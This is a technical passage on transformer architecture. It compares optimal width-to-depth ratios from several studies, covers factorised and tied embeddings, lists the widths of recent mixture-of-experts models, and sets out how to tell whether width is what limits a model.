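Liu and Gore derive a best shape from their fit to the Chinchilla models, in which width contributes 381/d to the loss and depth contributes 2.98/L. Minimising the sum for a fixed d²L gives

d/L = 381/(2 × 2.98) ≈ 64

At this ratio, the width term is twice the depth term. Ratios from about 20 to 180 raise the reducible loss (the part that more parameters and data could remove) less than 5% above its minimum.

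For a model with 7 billion parameters in its layers, the best shape would be 52 layers of width 3,340, but anything between 113 layers of width 2,270 and 26 layers of width 4,720 would do almost as well. All these widths exceed the training threshold of 920 in the worked example, and none reaches 10,000. At the best ratio of width to depth, a model of width 10,000 would have about 190 billion parameters.

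Very small models seem to prefer more depth. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained models of 152 shapes at twelve sizes, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The models predicted text one byte at a time, so the vocabulary had only 256 entries. These are some of the results at 20 million parameters:

| Layers | Width | Loss (nats per byte) |
| --- | --- | --- |
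| 1 | 1,276 | 1.291 |
| 4 | 640 | 1.093 |
| 8 | 448 | 1.070 |
| 16 | 324 | 1.060 |
| 24 | 272 | 1.057 |
| 40 | 196 | 1.059 |
| 64 | 168 | 1.063 |

Models with only a few layers did badly even though they were very wide. Otherwise, the loss again varied little near its minimum, and nearly halving the width from 324 to 168 changed it by only 0.003 nats. Sun and colleagues trained many of these shapes only once, so such small differences may be noise.

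The best depth rose from six layers at 0.3 million parameters to 40 at 50 million. A curve fitted to all the shapes gives a best depth proportional to N^0.46 and a best width proportional to N^0.27, where N is the number of parameters, so depth should grow faster than width. Extending the curve to 7 billion parameters, far outside the tested range, gives over 300 layers, but Sun and colleagues don't offer it as a rule for large models. They used the same basic training settings for all shapes and didn't match compute.

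The experiment also doesn't test one of the main reasons to widen a model, which is to let the output layer represent more of the possible predictions. An output layer for 256 bytes needs at most 255 dimensions to represent all of them, and the best model at 20 million parameters already had 272. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is usually too narrow to represent them all, so it may benefit more from extra width.

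*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on 30 models with 17 million to 7 billion parameters. According to its fit, width should grow by 27% and depth by only 9% each time compute doubles. In its largest comparison, a model with 64 layers had a loss 0.12 nats higher than one with 32 layers. The deeper model also had 7% fewer parameters, though this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

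Liu and Gore's formula predicts almost no difference in this case. If nearly all the parameters are in the layers, the two widths are about 2,900 and 4,200, and the width and depth terms add up to 0.18 nats for both models. A shortage of dimensions alone therefore can't easily explain the gap of 0.12 nats. The deeper model may instead have made poor use of its extra layers.

The DepthBench results support that explanation. In models with standard residual connections, the loss rose from 2.759 with 16 layers of width 1,216 to 2.782 with 32 layers of width 896. Wang and colleagues then tested designs that change how layers pass on information. With hyper-connections, which keep four parallel copies of the residual stream and mix them, the loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699 for the same change in shape. With attention residuals, which let each layer use the outputs of all earlier layers, it fell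 from 2.751 to 2.718. In both designs, the loss kept falling as the width decreased to 640.

In the standard 32-layer model, only about 8% of swaps between two later layers changed the loss by more than 15%, compared with 46% in the model with attention residuals. Many late layers in the standard model were therefore nearly interchangeable. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design, which makes their comparison more convincing than the other two.

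These designs also weaken the link between d and how many features a model can represent. In a standard model, everything one layer passes to the next has to fit into d numbers. With four streams, a model of width 640 passes on 2,560 numbers, and with attention residuals, a layer can retrieve information that later layers have obscured. So the results don't prove that 640 dimensions are enough for a standard model.

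The advantage of depth may not hold at every scale. At 1.6 billion parameters, deeper models still did better with attention residuals, but depth no longer had a clear benefit with hyper-connections. *Depth Memory* (2026) tested another residual design with the same protocol and found that moderate shapes were best at 400 million parameters, while at 1.6 billion the loss fell steadily with depth.

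A width-to-depth ratio near 64 is a reasonable starting point for a standard model, and tuning it precisely brings little benefit. A model with a newer residual design can probably be narrower and deeper, if its users can accept slower processing.

### When embeddings and states differ in size

Most models use the same width for token embeddings, internal states and output vectors, but these widths can differ. A factorised embedding table stores r numbers for each token, where r is smaller than the internal width d, and multiplies them by a shared r-by-d table to produce the d numbers that enter the first layer. For 32,000 tokens, d = 4,096 and r = 512, this takes 18.5 million parameters instead of 131 million.

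All the embeddings then lie in an r-dimensional subspace, so they can represent at most r orthogonal contrasts. The states can still use all d dimensions, because the layers add features that depend on context. The layers can also compute features from the token itself, such as whether it describes an extreme temperature, based on its position on the temperature axis.

Factorising the output table is riskier because no later layer can make up for what it discards. Godey and Artzi used this method in their compression experiment, with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Compression to 2,048 numbers removes about 92 million of 2 billion parameters, and it lowered performance on their benchmarks by 0.55 points. Factorising the input table to the same rank may well do less harm, but they didn't test that.

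A model with tied embeddings uses the same table for input and output, which saves Vd parameters, a large share of the total in a small model. In the DepthBench model of width 1,216, which uses separate tables, each table holds 15% of all parameters, compared with about 2% in Llama 2 7B.

Tying the embedding and output tables makes one vector serve two purposes. As an embedding, the vector for "hot" identifies the word the layers have just received, and as an output vector it has to match contexts where "hot" comes next. Since a vector has a large dot product with itself, the state after "hot" starts out with a high score for another "hot", which the layers have to cancel. Guha found that most models with strongly overlapping embeddings were tied, but some untied models also had strong overlap and some tied models did not, so tying can't be the whole explanation. Separate tables relieve the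 conflict between the two uses but don't change the output layer's limit of 2s, which depends only on d.

Storage is often the main cost of retrieval embeddings for search engines. Ten million vectors of 4,096 numbers take up 164 GB at four bytes per number, and keeping only the first 256 numbers of each reduces this to 10 GB. Shortening random vectors this way raises the typical cosine between them from 1/64 to 1/16, which makes interference four times as large. Training can reduce the damage by also rewarding good results from the shortened vectors, which pushes the most useful information into the first positions. The model that produces the vectors keeps its full width, so success with 256 numbers doesn't show that a model of width 256 would be enough.

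### Widths of current open models

Most of the largest open models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The table gives the figures from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026) and the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Active parameters are those that process a given token.

| Model | Width | Layers | Width/layers | Parameters | Active |
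| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 43 | 95 | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| GLM-5 | 6,144 | 80 | 77 | 744 billion | 40 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 61 | 118 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 93 | 77 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

All four ratios fall between 20 and 180, but that range comes from models without experts. The formula 12Ld² doesn't apply to models with experts. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would give 38 billion parameters, but the model has 1.6 trillion, mostly in its experts.

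Developers can therefore add parameters without adding width. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but less than half its width. According to ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6*, a company blog post, Moonshot's earlier model K2.6 had a trillion parameters, 61 layers and the same width as K3, 7,168. K3 has 50% more layers than K2.6 and 896 experts per layer instead of 384. In the worked example with 100 active features, typical interference at a width of 7,168 would be 0.12.

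Hardware influences many of these choices. All the widths in the table are multiples of 1,024, and Guha notes that designers usually choose widths by rule of thumb, generally powers of 2 that suit GPUs. The developers of GLM-5 increased the width from 5,120 in the earlier GLM-4.5, and reduced the number of layers to 80 to limit communication between the processors that hold different experts. They also used a third fewer attention heads, each with 256 dimensions instead of 192, which kept training computation the same but reduced the computation needed to generate text. They remark that DeepSeek had matched its number of heads to one chip, Nvidia's H800, and that this number doesn't suit other hardware.

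The stated width no longer describes every part of these models. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, most experts in Kimi K3 work with a compressed state of 3,584 numbers, and the model then expands their combined output to 7,168. DeepSeek-V4 uses a more stable variant of hyper-connections to keep four parallel residual streams, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes 28,672 numbers from layer to layer, four times its stated width. With careful engineering, the extra streams added only 6.7% to the time for a stage of training, whereas quadrupling d in every layer would multiply the layers' parameters by about 16.

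The extra streams may add less room than fully independent streams would. Wang and colleagues measured how many effectively independent streams remain after repeated mixing in DepthBench's small models. They found about 1.4 to 1.7 out of four for the stable variant and 2.5 to 2.8 for the original hyper-connections. Without a similar measurement on the full-sized model, the DeepSeek figures don't establish an effective width of 28,672.

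### Finding out what limits a model

When a model confuses opposites or predicts badly, several observations suggest that it is too narrow:

- Its errors are concentrated in contexts with many plausible next words, and they shrink in wider models, while predictions with one possible next word hardly change.
- A probe for hot and cold gives noisy readings on single texts but separates the two clearly when averaged over many texts. The noise increases with the number of other active features.
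- Rare contrasts are missing from the states, even though the training data contained plenty of examples and wider models trained on the same data have them.
- In a fit of the loss, the width term is much more than twice the depth term.

Other observations point to data, depth, training or the readout:

- The loss is low on the training data but high on new text. The model then has too little data for its size, and more width can make matters worse. In *Protocol-Aware Tokenization and Architecture Co-Design for Wireless Packet Foundation Models* (2026), a 12-layer model of network traffic severely overfitted when its developers widened it from 768 to 1,536.
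- The loss is still falling steadily when training stops, which suggests that more training would help.
- Adding layers at the same width helps more than spending the same compute on width, which suggests that the model is too shallow.
- Freely adjusted vectors of the same width can do the task, but the trained model can't. This happened on the LIMIT search dataset, and it shows that the difficulty lies in learning.
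- A non-linear readout recovers the contrast and a linear one doesn't. The information is then present in the state, and the later layers may be able to use it.

A high cosine between the embeddings of "hot" and "cold" belongs on neither list, because it mostly reflects what the two words share.

Liu and Gore's formula can quantify some of these signs. When a designer has divided a compute budget optimally, data, width and depth contribute to the reducible loss in the proportions 3:2:1. For a model with d = 1,024, 24 layers and 300 billion training tokens, the contributions are 0.16, 0.37 and 0.12 nats respectively, so width accounts for more than half of the reducible loss instead of a third. Doubling the width would quadruple the compute and lower the loss by 0.19 nats. Using the same compute for four times as many layers would lower it by 0.09, and for four times as much data by 0.06.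 The coefficients come from the Chinchilla models, so a designer would have to refit them for a different architecture or dataset.

A controlled experiment is more reliable than any of these signs, but changing a model's width normally changes its number of parameters too. Godey and Artzi's compression experiment largely avoided this problem for the output layer, because all the models had identical layers. The models still ranged from 1.8 to 2 billion parameters, but the differences in loss were much larger than that range would explain.

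To test how width affects the internal states, researchers could train models with d = 1,024 and d = 2,048 that have the same number of layers, the same attention size and the same training data. To keep the parameters per layer equal, they would enlarge the narrower model's MLP from 8,192 to 20,480 neurons. Both models should compress the final state to 1,024 numbers, so that the output layer has the same limit in each. The researchers would tune the learning rate separately for each width, repeat each run with several random starting values, and measure the loss in ambiguous contexts and the accuracy of probes for common and rare contrasts.

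The extra neurons could help the narrower model compute more features and so hide some of the harm from its smaller width. A second comparison should therefore keep the MLP at 8,192 neurons and let the parameter count fall. If the wider model does better in both comparisons, and the noise in its probes falls roughly as 1/√d, width was the limit. If its advantage disappears when the parameter counts are equal, the model probably needed more parameters, which additional layers or experts could also provide.
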